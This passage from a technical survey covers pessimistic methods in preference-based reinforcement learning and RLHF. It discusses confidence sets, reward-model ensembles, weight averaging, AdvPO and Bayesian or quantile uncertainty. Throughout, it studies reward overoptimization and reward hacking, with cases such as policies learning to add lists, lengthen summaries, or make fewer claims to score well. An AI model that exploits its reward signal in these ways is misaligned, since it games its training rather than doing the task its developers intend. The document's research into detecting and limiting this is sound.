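Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed the linear assumption. Their confidence set contains every reward function in a chosen class whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the highest. In the four-response problem after a₂ wins, the log-likelihood of the a₂–a₃ comparison is only 1.1 lower under the true θ₁ than under the estimate, so a set with ζ = 3 would usually contain the true weights. The method needs no covariance matrix, so in principle the class could consist of neural networks.

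The learner chooses the policy with the highest value of

minimum over the set of [ average reward of the policy − average reward of reference responses ]

The reference term has the same purpose as v, and Zhan and colleagues recommend taking the reference responses from the distribution that supplied one response in each compared pair. If the confidence set contains the true reward function, the resulting policy is at least as good as that distribution. Jiang and Xie describe a similar improvement guarantee for sequences of decisions.

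The guarantee for competing with another policy depends on a coverage coefficient, which is the largest value of a ratio over all reward functions in the class, or zero if no value is positive. The ratio is a function's average error on the difference in reward between the other policy's responses and the reference responses, divided by its root-mean-square error on the differences in reward between compared responses. The coefficient is large if a function can fit the comparisons well and still misjudge the other policy. Zhan and colleagues show that it is at most the square root of the single-policy concentrability when the reference is chosen as they recommend, and that it can be much smaller if the class is simple. For linear rewards, their guarantee matches Zhu and colleagues' up to logarithmic factors.

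Finding the best policy against the worst reward function is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues propose replacing the strict confidence set with a penalty for fitting the comparisons badly. A developer would then train a reward network to lower the policy's advantage over the reference responses while still fitting the comparisons, and a policy network to raise that advantage.

Better algorithms can't remove the dependence on coverage if they learn only from comparisons between responses sampled from a fixed starting policy. For all such algorithms, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound that depends on both coverage and the number of dimensions. Earlier worst-case results used starting policies that almost never produce the best response, so a learner needs exponentially many samples to see it even once.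 The newer bound describes how quickly the error can shrink once there is enough data to learn something.

### Comparisons of whole sequences

Annotators can also compare sequences of decisions, such as two courses of treatment. Zhan and colleagues prove that the usual per-step coverage condition for offline reinforcement learning is not enough for such comparisons.

For example, suppose half the recorded patients received treatment A and then B, the other half received B and then A, and the first treatment doesn't affect the state at the second visit. Each treatment then appears half the time at each visit. If A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's at both visits, the two recorded courses have equal total rewards, so each wins half of the comparisons. The same happens if A's reward is 0.5 lower at both visits. A learner therefore can't determine from any number of these comparisons whether to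 give A twice or B twice.

Zhan and colleagues therefore require coverage of whole sequences, which can be exponentially worse because the ratios for single steps multiply.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, require only step-by-step coverage. They assume that the total reward is a sum over steps, and that both sequences in every pair come from one policy that chooses each action based only on the current state. In the treatment example, such a policy would sometimes give A twice or B twice, and comparisons with those courses would show which treatment is better. In Zhan and colleagues' impossibility result, the two sequences can come from different distributions, and only one of them must meet the coverage condition.

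Ren and Xie's algorithm works like PSPI, but in each round it also searches for a reward function that fits the comparisons. With H steps and step-by-step coverage C, the loss scales as H²√(C/n), apart from factors that depend on the choice model.

The sum over steps is essential. Ren and Xie prove that if a sequence succeeds only when every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2^H recorded sequences, even when each record includes the outcome itself instead of a comparison.

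Their result helps little with language models. If each word is an action, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so only one sequence of words leads to each state. Data that covers the last step of a response must then cover the whole response. Treating the response as a single action therefore requires little additional coverage.

### Faster rates without a penalty

The √(1/n) rates describe the worst case, in which the best response is only slightly better than another. When the gap is wide, an estimate can have a large error and still lead to the right choice. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the amount of data a learner needs to rank responses correctly depends on the margin (the gap between true rewards) and on how well the comparisons connect the responses.

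*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a bound of this kind. For any threshold k, the share of pairs that the learned reward ranks correctly is at least

(share of pairs whose true rewards differ by k or more) − (error term) / (k² × connectivity)

The error term shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. But the bound averages over pairs, and a model can rank almost every compared pair correctly and still give its highest score to a bad response, as in the four-response problem.

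Other results bound the loss of the policy itself. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves a sharper bound for simply choosing the response with the highest estimated reward, assuming that people's preferences are usually clear. Zhan and colleagues prove a similar result for annotators who compare single actions by the total reward that would follow if every later action were optimal. Zhu and colleagues point out that pessimism is difficult with such feedback because the comparisons give no information about an action's value when later actions follow any other policy.

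Zhan and colleagues' learner uses no penalty and takes the action with the highest estimate. They assume that the chance of a gap smaller than α between the best action and another is at most (α/α₀)^β, where α₀ sets the scale and a larger β means small gaps are rarer. With N comparisons at each step, the loss shrinks as N^(−β/(β+2)). That is 1/N if no gap is smaller than α₀ (infinite β), but only N^(−1/3) if β is 1. The loss shrinks faster than the usual 1/√N only if β is above 2.

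This learner also needs broader coverage than a pessimistic one. In each state that the best policy visits, the comparisons must include the best action. A simple way to meet the full condition is to give every possible action some chance of being compared with the best one. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of actions, so it is useless if each possible response counts as a separate action.

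*On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) achieves a much faster convergence rate for linear rewards, also without a penalty. Its algorithm, RL-LOW, converts the share of comparisons that each response wins against another into an estimated reward difference. To compare two responses that may never have been compared directly in the data, it writes their feature difference as a weighted sum of the feature differences that do appear there. If many sets of weights work, it uses the one whose estimate should have the least variance. It then picks the response estimated to have at least as high a reward as every other response.

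For large n, the expected loss is at most exp(−n/(cH)), where c is a constant and H measures how hard the problem is. For each inferior response, Chen and Tan divide the variance measure for its comparison with the best response by the square of the gap between the two responses, and H is the largest result. If the gap that determines H is five times smaller, the learner needs 25 times as many comparisons. They also prove that no method can improve the dependence on H in general. Even in the worst case, RL-LOW's expected loss shrinks as 1/√n, slightly faster than the √(log n / n) they derive for pessimistic maximum likelihood.

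This doesn't contradict the example in which maximum likelihood never improves, because Chen and Tan hold each pair's share of the comparisons fixed as n grows. In the four-response problem, a₂ and a₃ are compared only once, so their share is 1/n. The variance measure for comparing a₁ with a₄ is then n, so H grows at least as fast as n, and the bound on the loss doesn't shrink. RL-LOW would have to estimate θ₁ from that single comparison, and would make the same mistake as maximum likelihood whenever a₂ won.

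Chen and Tan also require that the feature difference between any two responses to the same prompt can be reconstructed from the feature differences of the compared responses. They prove that without this condition no method can reliably find the best response, even with unlimited data, and they exclude such problems. A pessimistic learner can still use data from these problems, because Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is useful for any policy that the comparisons cover well relative to the reference, not only the best one.

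## Does an ensemble of reward models give a usable lower bound?

Zhu and colleagues' lower bound works for a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, but the features of a neural reward model usually change as it trains. Many researchers therefore train an ensemble of reward models separately on the same comparisons and treat their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, as An and colleagues did with Q-functions.

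### Three ways to combine the scores

Let R₁, …, R_k be the scores that k reward models give to one response. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning them into a single reward:

mean optimization: average of R₁, …, R_k
worst-case optimization: lowest of R₁, …, R_k
uncertainty-weighted optimization: average − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Only the second and third rules are pessimistic.

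Suppose ten reward models score two responses to the same prompt. One is an honest answer, and all ten models give it 1. The other is a suspect answer that has the style of a good one but is actually worse. Eight models overrate it and give it 2, while the other two give it −1. The variance of its scores is 1.44, so with λ = 0.5 the rules give these rewards:

| Rule | Suspect response | Honest response | Choice |
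|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.4 | 1 | suspect |
| Minimum | −1 | 1 | honest |
| Mean minus λ × variance | 0.68 | 1 | honest |

The variance rule also picks the suspect response unless λ is above about 0.28. If all ten models wrongly give that response a reward of 2, the variance is zero, so all three rules give it 2 and choose it.

The lowest score in an ensemble is a true lower bound on a response's reward if at least one model doesn't overrate the response. Suppose each model is equally likely to overrate or underrate it. With five independent models, the chance that all of them overrate it is one in 32. If the errors are normally distributed and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is one in six with five models and still one in 11 with ten. Optimization raises these odds because it searches for responses that all the models score highly, including those that all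 of them overrate. The earlier confidence bounds hold with a probability that the learner chooses in advance, but the probability that an ensemble's minimum is a true lower bound can't be calculated without knowing how the models' errors are related.

The variance rule also differs from an ordinary confidence bound in that it subtracts a multiple of the variance rather than of the standard error. If every score doubles, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so a λ that suits one set of reward models may be far too large for another whose scores cover a wider range.

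### Scores without a common zero

Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the preferences it predicts. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the minimum score across the ensemble is therefore meaningless if the models have different constants.

For example, suppose model A scores two responses 3 and 1, and model B scores them 9 and 12. A's score is the minimum for both responses, so the learner picks the first. Subtracting 10 from both of B's scores doesn't change the preferences B predicts, but the minimums become −1 and 1, and the learner picks the second response. The variance rule with λ = 0.5 reverses its choice in the same way. The mean favors the second response in both cases, because adding a constant to one model's scores shifts every response's mean equally.

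Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small term to the training loss that penalizes the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. This pulls the center of every model's scores toward zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) addresses a similar problem in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A DPO policy implies a reward for each response, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The method takes the lowest implied reward among several policies, after correcting each policy's reward with a term computed from the records outside that policy's share of the data.

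### A test with simulated annotators

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in 2023, using a gold reward model as Gao and colleagues had done. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models in the main runs had 44 million. Each ensemble contained five proxies with the same training data and settings but different random seeds, which determined the data order and the final layer's starting weights. In the noisy runs, all five learned from the same labels, 25% of which were wrong.

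The first test was best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL distance of about 8.4 nats. All three rules raised the final gold score over the single-proxy average, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimization in either case, but with noisy labels the gold score under the mean rose and then fell.

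The second test trained the policy for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single proxy, eliminating overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse. Pessimism therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before its quality declined.

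During PPO with noisy labels, the variance of the five proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized their mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. This fits the intended explanation, since a policy that maximizes the mean can move toward responses that only some of the proxies overrate. Four or five proxies worked noticeably better than three, and the gains remained when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

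This test may favor ensembles because its noise consists of random label flips, which have no pattern that all the proxies could learn and apply to new responses. Human annotators also make systematic mistakes. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, note that tired or poorly motivated annotators may judge by length, bullet points or politeness. Reward models trained on such judgements can all learn the same preference, and their disagreement would not reveal it.

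### How large should the penalty be?

Coste and colleagues found that many values of λ worked well, but they chose among them by checking the gold score, which a developer who relies on human judgements doesn't have. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer a way to derive λ. They treat a response's reward r as uncertain, with each model's score equally likely to be right, and replace it with

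−β log( average of exp(−r/β) )

This is the entropic risk measure. An adversary chooses the models' weights to minimize the weighted average score plus β times the KL divergence between those weights and equal weights. The minimizing weights are proportional to exp(−score/β). For the suspect response with β = 1, the combined weight of the two low-scoring models rises from 20% to 83%. The weighted average falls to −0.50, the KL penalty is 0.93, and the response's reward is their sum, 0.43.

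All three rules follow from this formula. When β is very large, changing the weights costs too much and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the result is the minimum. If the uncertain reward has a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the variance rule is an approximation that becomes accurate as β grows. For the suspect response, the two give these values:

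| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Entropic formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.60 | −1.48 |

With β = 1, the variance rule isn't pessimistic enough, because it ignores the skew in the scores, two of which are far below the rest. With β = 0.25, it gives −1.48, although no model scored the response below −1. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ensemble split the same way, and object that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. The variance rule can also prefer a response that every model scores lower. If all ten models give a third response −1.2, the rule with λ = 2 ranks it above the suspect response. The mean, the minimum and the entropic formula never make this mistake.

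Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL penalty coefficient as β, which would avoid tuning λ separately. This would make the penalty much larger than the ones that worked in the 2023 experiment. That experiment's KL coefficient of 0.01 gives λ = 50, whereas Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n with λ = 0.5. At β = 0.01, the entropic formula gives the suspect response −0.98, almost the minimum. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and need not be equal. They also suggest that tuning λ may compensate for an ensemble whose variance doesn't match its real uncertainty. The formula shows what each rule assumes, but developers still have to decide how pessimistic to be.

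The variance is hard to estimate from a few models. If the scores come from a normal distribution, a variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71% with five models and 47% even with ten. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles. Applying the entropic formula directly to a few scores gives a result that is too high on average and that, when β is small, depends heavily on the lowest score.

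Uncertainty alone does not imply a penalty. The same paper also uses Bayesian inference to derive a version of the formula with plus signs in place of both minus signs. With β = 1, this version scores the suspect response at 1.79, above the mean. The pessimistic version is a choice to guard against a policy that exploits errors in the reward.

### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues studied ensembles with human preference data instead of labels from a gold model. They also varied pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large amount of general text before developers adapt it to the comparisons (fine-tuning) to make a reward model. The models in most ensembles share their pretraining and differ only in fine-tuning. The researchers pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one with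 five random seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

These models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more on the responses that best-of-n selected. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run scored that response higher than models from other runs did. This gap persisted in larger models. Models with the same pretraining share some of the errors that optimization exploits, so an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed underestimates uncertainty.

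The win rate is how often a still larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the starting policy. For best-of-n with the largest reward models, it was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of five models that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with the mean of five that differed in pretraining. The other rules for combining scores gave similar results, and the mean was usually at or near the top. The minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation did slightly better with smaller models on the Reddit task, but the minimum was worse overall. The advantage that pessimistic rules had over the mean in the noisy gold-model experiment therefore did not carry over reliably to human data.

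Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did. The score from the larger reward model eventually fell in many runs with a single reward model or a fine-tuning ensemble. With pretraining ensembles, it fell only when the reward models were the smallest size. Scores from PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on the preference data, showed more decline. The larger reward model had trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it probably shared some of their errors.

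Even the pretraining ensembles did not prevent several undesirable behaviors. About 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the dialogue data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning roughly 50% of responses did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original text, although annotators had only a slight preference for longer summaries. Policies trained to summarize news accurately learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

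These runs used the mean, so they do not directly test the minimum. Taking the minimum might have reduced the lists, because only three of the five reward models produced the 50% rate when used alone. It would probably have had less effect on length, which grew substantially with every model. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to ensembles underestimating uncertainty far from the training data, though they often estimate it well near the boundary between good and bad responses. Optimization can push the policy into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

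### Why disagreement misses a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the problem mathematically. Suppose each of J models has an error with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. Then

variance of the mean score's error = σ² (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J
expected variance among the models' scores = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1) / J

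When five reward models have independent errors with mean zero and variance σ², the error of their average has variance 0.2σ², and the expected variance of their predictions around that average is 0.8σ². If each pair of errors instead has a correlation of 0.9, these variances become 0.92σ² and 0.08σ². As the errors become more correlated, the average becomes less reliable but the models disagree less, so a penalty based on disagreement shrinks when it should grow.

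The scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. If a response's true quality were one unit lower and every model overrated it by one unit more, the scores would be the same. Detecting the error takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new human judgements or an answer that a program can check.

Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of four reward models and found them so correlated that the average of the four models' scores was about as reliable as that of 1.5 independent models. Adding more models with equally correlated errors would never make the ensemble worth more than about 1.8 independent ones. The measurement may exaggerate the correlation because it used another learned model as the standard of quality, and any error in that standard looks like an error that all the tested models share.

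They also compared six ways of combining five reward models, including the minimum and an uncertainty penalty, on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Each rule picked one of 32 attempts by a small language model. The mean picked a correct attempt for 10.0% of the 120 test problems, and the minimum and the uncertainty penalty each for 10.8%, a difference well within chance. Using all five reward models beat the average single reward model by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The small language model solved only 3% of the problems in a typical attempt, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference between the rules.

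### What more models can and cannot fix

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about when averaging reward models helps. It applies if a developer draws n reward models independently from one distribution, for instance by repeating the training with new random seeds, and finds the best policy for their mean score with a KL penalty. As n grows, that policy's expected true reward approaches that of the best policy for the distribution's average reward model. The bound on the remaining difference shrinks as 1/√n, so halving the bound takes four times as many models.

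If the average reward model is correct, the policy ends up as good as one trained on the true reward. If the average is biased, adding models brings the policy closer to the best one for the biased reward. This matches what Eisenstein and colleagues observed. Varying the fine-tuning seed across the ensemble averages out random variation from fine-tuning, and varying the pretraining seed also averages out some of the variation from pretraining. Neither removes bias from the annotators or from how the model represents text.

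The theorem is more informative about the direction of improvement than about its size, because the bound contains a constant that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the constant can reach about five billion. Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles. Their result concerns the mean, so it gives no reason to prefer the minimum.

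As with Q-functions, taking the minimum over an ensemble of reward models becomes more pessimistic as models are added, even though the developer has learned nothing new about people's preferences. In the bandit, by contrast, the penalty shrinks as the learner gets more records.

### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble of five large reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of one. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reduces both by using a single network with several final layers, or heads. Each head turns the same features into its own score, and the policy trains on the lowest score.

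The experiment used three heads on a network with 1.3 billion parameters, a policy of the same size, and a gold model with 6.7 billion. The policy's gold score was similar to its score with three separate reward models, and the decline seen with a single model largely disappeared. The heads needed one pass through the training data, compared with three for the separate models. The experiment covered one instruction dataset, and its ensemble had three members, fewer than the four or five that worked best for Coste and colleagues.

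Heads on a shared network are even more likely to make the same mistakes. If the network gives a good response and a bad one the same features, each head scores them equally, so disagreement between heads can't distinguish them. Ahmed and colleagues cite Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to actual error on summarization tasks. They suggest that it may work better on more open-ended questions, but warn that too many heads might add more noise than useful variety.

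In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model and average their weights to make a single reward model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. With a linear reward, averaging the weights would be the same as averaging the scores. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, and averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually produces a poor model. Averaging works in *WARM* because fine-tuning from a common starting point keeps the weights close enough for the averaged model to be at least about as accurate as the originals.

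On summarization tasks, a policy trained with the merged reward model beat a policy trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by the researchers' stand-in for human preference. Merging ten models instead of two kept the measured quality high for longer, although it still fell eventually. Weight averaging was also less affected by wrong labels than an ordinary ensemble, which averages the scores of models that have each memorized wrong labels. Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging mostly keeps what the separate training runs learned in common.

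Merging reward models can give a better estimate, but it does not give a lower bound. The merged model produces one score for each response, so there is no disagreement to penalize, and averaging would keep any feature that every run overrates. Merging also requires the models to share pretraining, while the more robust ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* used models that were pretrained separately.

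### Use in recent models

Google DeepMind used weight-averaged reward models to train Gemma 3, a widely released family of models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with an improved version of WARM, with the reward models trained on human feedback. The training also used rewards from running code and from math problems with known answers. The description doesn't mention taking the minimum of the reward models' scores or penalizing disagreement between them.

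*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies overoptimization with an ensemble of three reward models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on random resamples of the data. The ensemble provides the reward for training the policy and the measure of uncertainty that the paper uses to analyse how reward hacking develops.

Other developers avoid learned rewards where they can. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the language model Mellum 2 finished its training on tasks whose answers a program could check, partly to avoid training a separate reward model, whose noise could dominate the training signal. This removes the need for a lower bound on a learned reward, but only for such tasks.

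## Can a single reward model supply its own uncertainty penalty?

An ensemble requires several reward models, and models trained on the same comparisons often make the same mistakes. Several research groups have therefore tried to get an uncertainty penalty with a single reward model, using the features it computes, the spread of people's ratings, or a second network that detects unfamiliar responses.

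### A score without an error bar

Training a reward model produces one set of weights. Other sets may fit the comparisons almost as well and give a new response a very different score, but ordinary training does not record them. The Bradley-Terry probability does not measure this uncertainty in the scores. It is 50% for any two responses with equal scores, whether annotators split evenly over thousands of similar pairs or never saw anything like either response.

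Hahami and colleagues add that the usual training labels discard information, because a preference held with 51% confidence gets the same label as one held with 99%. They suggest recording the confidence and training with a measure such as the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the recorded one.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the harm using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip, and the reward model gives 8 to a concise, useful answer and 20 to a long one full of buzzwords. The four responses in the group average 9, so the useful answer's normalized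 score is −0.15 and the long one's is 1.66. Training then makes the useful answer less likely, and the score of 20 alone doesn't show that it was unreliable.

### A confidence region for the last layer

The last step of a reward model is usually linear. The network turns prompt x and response y into a list of d numbers, the embedding e(x, y), and the reward is the weighted sum φ̂ᵀe(x, y). Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, treat the embedding as fixed after training and the weights φ̂ as uncertain. They measure the uncertainty of one response's reward as

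b √( e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y) )

where M is the sum of eeᵀ over all the responses in the comparisons, plus a small constant times the identity matrix. This is the linear penalty from pessimistic value iteration, with learned features in place of given ones. Developers can compute M⁻¹ once in advance, after which each penalty takes about d² operations.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the true reward differs from the estimate by at most this amount plus a constant, with a stated probability. They drop the constant because it doesn't affect comparisons between responses, but without it the formula no longer bounds the error.

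M can also understate uncertainty because it adds up the responses themselves, whereas Zhu and colleagues built their matrix from the differences between compared responses. If every response in the data is polite, politeness cancels out of every comparison and the data contain no information about its value, yet it counts as well measured under M. If the weight on politeness is wrong by a fixed amount, b must grow with the square root of the number of comparisons for the bound to hold. Zhang and colleagues chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15, looking for high reward on validation prompts and uncertainty that stopped rising during training. The resulting penalty has no known probability of covering the error.

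### Why AdvPO is less pessimistic

Their training method, AdvPO, applies the worst case to the policy as a whole. It considers all weights φ for which

√( (φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ) ≤ b

and finds those that make the policy look worst compared with a set of reference responses. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. The policy then maximizes

φ̂ᵀg − b √( gᵀM⁻¹g ) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

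Apart from the KL penalty, this has the same form as Zhu and colleagues' lower bound, with the reference responses supplying the vector v.

Suppose a policy writes two kinds of response equally often. Compared with the reference, the first kind has one unit more of a poorly measured feature and the second has one unit less. If the square root is 1 for each, a penalty on every response subtracts b from the policy's average reward. AdvPO subtracts nothing, because the policy's average embedding equals the reference's. If the feature is worth more than estimated, the reward model scores the first kind too low and the second too high by the same amount, so its estimate of the policy's average reward is still correct.

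Zhang and colleagues prove in general that the square root for an average embedding is never larger than the average of the separate square roots. This is why they call AdvPO less pessimistic than a penalty on each sample. The proof assumes the same b for both penalties, and it does not show that AdvPO produces a better policy.

### How AdvPO performed

Zhang and colleagues first checked their uncertainty measure against a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model, using a proxy and a policy with 7 billion parameters each. They flipped 30% of the training labels and removed the KL penalty to provoke overoptimization. On both dialogue and Reddit summaries, the measured uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked this gap less well, especially on summaries, and using five models didn't fix this. The gold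 score eventually fell on both datasets under ordinary PPO but stayed high under AdvPO, which also kept the policy closer to the starting model.

They then trained reward models on real human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts to summarize. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped. If it declared a tie or its two verdicts conflicted, three people voted.

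| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: win / tie / loss (%) | Summaries: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Same uncertainty measure, penalty on each response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Three-model ensemble, penalty on each response | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

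AdvPO won every comparison, but much of its advantage on summaries seems to come from the reference responses, which were good summaries. It leads PPO by 57 points, but by only 16 when PPO also uses the references, and it leads its own version without references by 57. The comparison with PPO plus references is the fairest test of the pessimism itself. AdvPO leads that comparison on both datasets, but on either one alone, two equally good methods would show a lead that large by chance more than 5% of the time.

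The choice of checkpoints may also have favored AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, measured by the reward model that PPO was exploiting. For AdvPO, they kept one with high reward where uncertainty was no longer rising. Using the uncertainty measure to decide when to stop might therefore give ordinary PPO part of the same improvement.

### Bayesian last layers

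A Bayesian treatment of the last layer avoids the problem with M. The Laplace approximation starts from a normal prior on the last-layer weights and replaces the exact posterior with a normal distribution centered on the trained weights. Its inverse covariance matrix is

H = λI + sum over comparisons of p(1 − p) u uᵀ

where u is the difference between the two responses' embeddings, p is the predicted chance that the first response wins, and λ sets the strength of the prior. If v is the difference between the embeddings of two new responses, the variance of their estimated reward difference is vᵀH⁻¹v. A feature shared by all compared responses adds nothing to H, so its weight stays uncertain. The factor p(1 − p) again reflects that lopsided comparisons carry little information.

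The calculation takes little compute. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to an already trained reward model whose final layer has about 512 parameters, without changing how the model trains. The paper uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask people about next, which reduces the uncertainty instead of penalizing it. Hahami and colleagues recommend this kind of model for pessimism because its rewards are normally distributed, which makes their penalty of variance/(2β) exact.

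*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that applied the Laplace approximation to small layers added throughout the network and used the resulting uncertainty to reduce overoptimization in best-of-n. The paper's own model infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations, so a user can change the preferences it follows without retraining it.

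*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a different risk, that an error in the last layer makes training encourage a response it should discourage. It calculates the smallest change in that layer's weights that would bring a response's score to the group average. The size of this change is the gap between the score and the average, divided by the distance between the response's features and the group's average features. For example, if a response scores 1 above the average and its features are 2 units from the group's average features, a change of 0.5 is enough. The method assumes that weight changes of equal size are equally plausible in every direction, whereas the Laplace posterior allows larger changes in directions where the comparisons are uninformative.

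All these methods depend on the embedding and, like ensembles of heads on a shared network, can't distinguish two responses with the same features. They estimate the difference in reward between those responses as exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

### Learning a distribution of ratings

A reward model can also predict how ratings of a response would vary. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trains one to predict quantiles. The 5% quantile, for example, is the value that 5% of ratings fall below. For this quantile, the training loss multiplies the size of the error by 0.95 when the prediction is above the actual rating and by 0.05 when it is below. The average loss is therefore lowest when about 5% of the ratings are below the prediction.

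Dorka froze an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and used its features to predict 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Most of this training used absolute ratings instead of comparisons. A second network, trained on comparisons, weights the attributes based on the prompt. The final quantiles are weighted sums of the attributes' quantiles. Adding quantiles this way is exact only if the attributes rise and fall together. If a response that scores badly on one attribute often scores well on another, the sum underestimates the low quantiles.

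On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, the quantile model scored 91.2. A similar model without quantiles scored 90.8, and the Bradley-Terry model that supplied the features scored 83.6. Most of the improvement over the Bradley-Terry model therefore doesn't depend on predicting a distribution.

For training a policy, Dorka replaced the average predicted rating with the average of −exp(−λr) over the quantiles. This uses all the quantiles and gives low ratings more weight, although Hahami and colleagues describe it as optimizing the lower quantiles. When applied to individual responses, it ranks them in the same order as their entropic formula with β = 1/λ. Suppose everyone rates one answer 0.6, while 70% of people rate another 0.9 and the rest rate it 0. The second has the higher average, 0.63, but with λ = 1 the exponential rule scores the first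 higher.

By the end of training, the policy trained with this rule had higher predicted rewards at the 5% to 25% quantiles than one trained on the average, and about the same predicted average. Dorka concludes that the rule leads to fewer very poor responses. However, the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the experiment can't show whether either policy exploited that model's errors.

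### Ignorance or disagreement?

Dorka states that the model captures aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more data would not remove, such as differences in taste between annotators. The pessimistic methods in earlier sections penalize epistemic uncertainty, and either kind can be high when the other is low.

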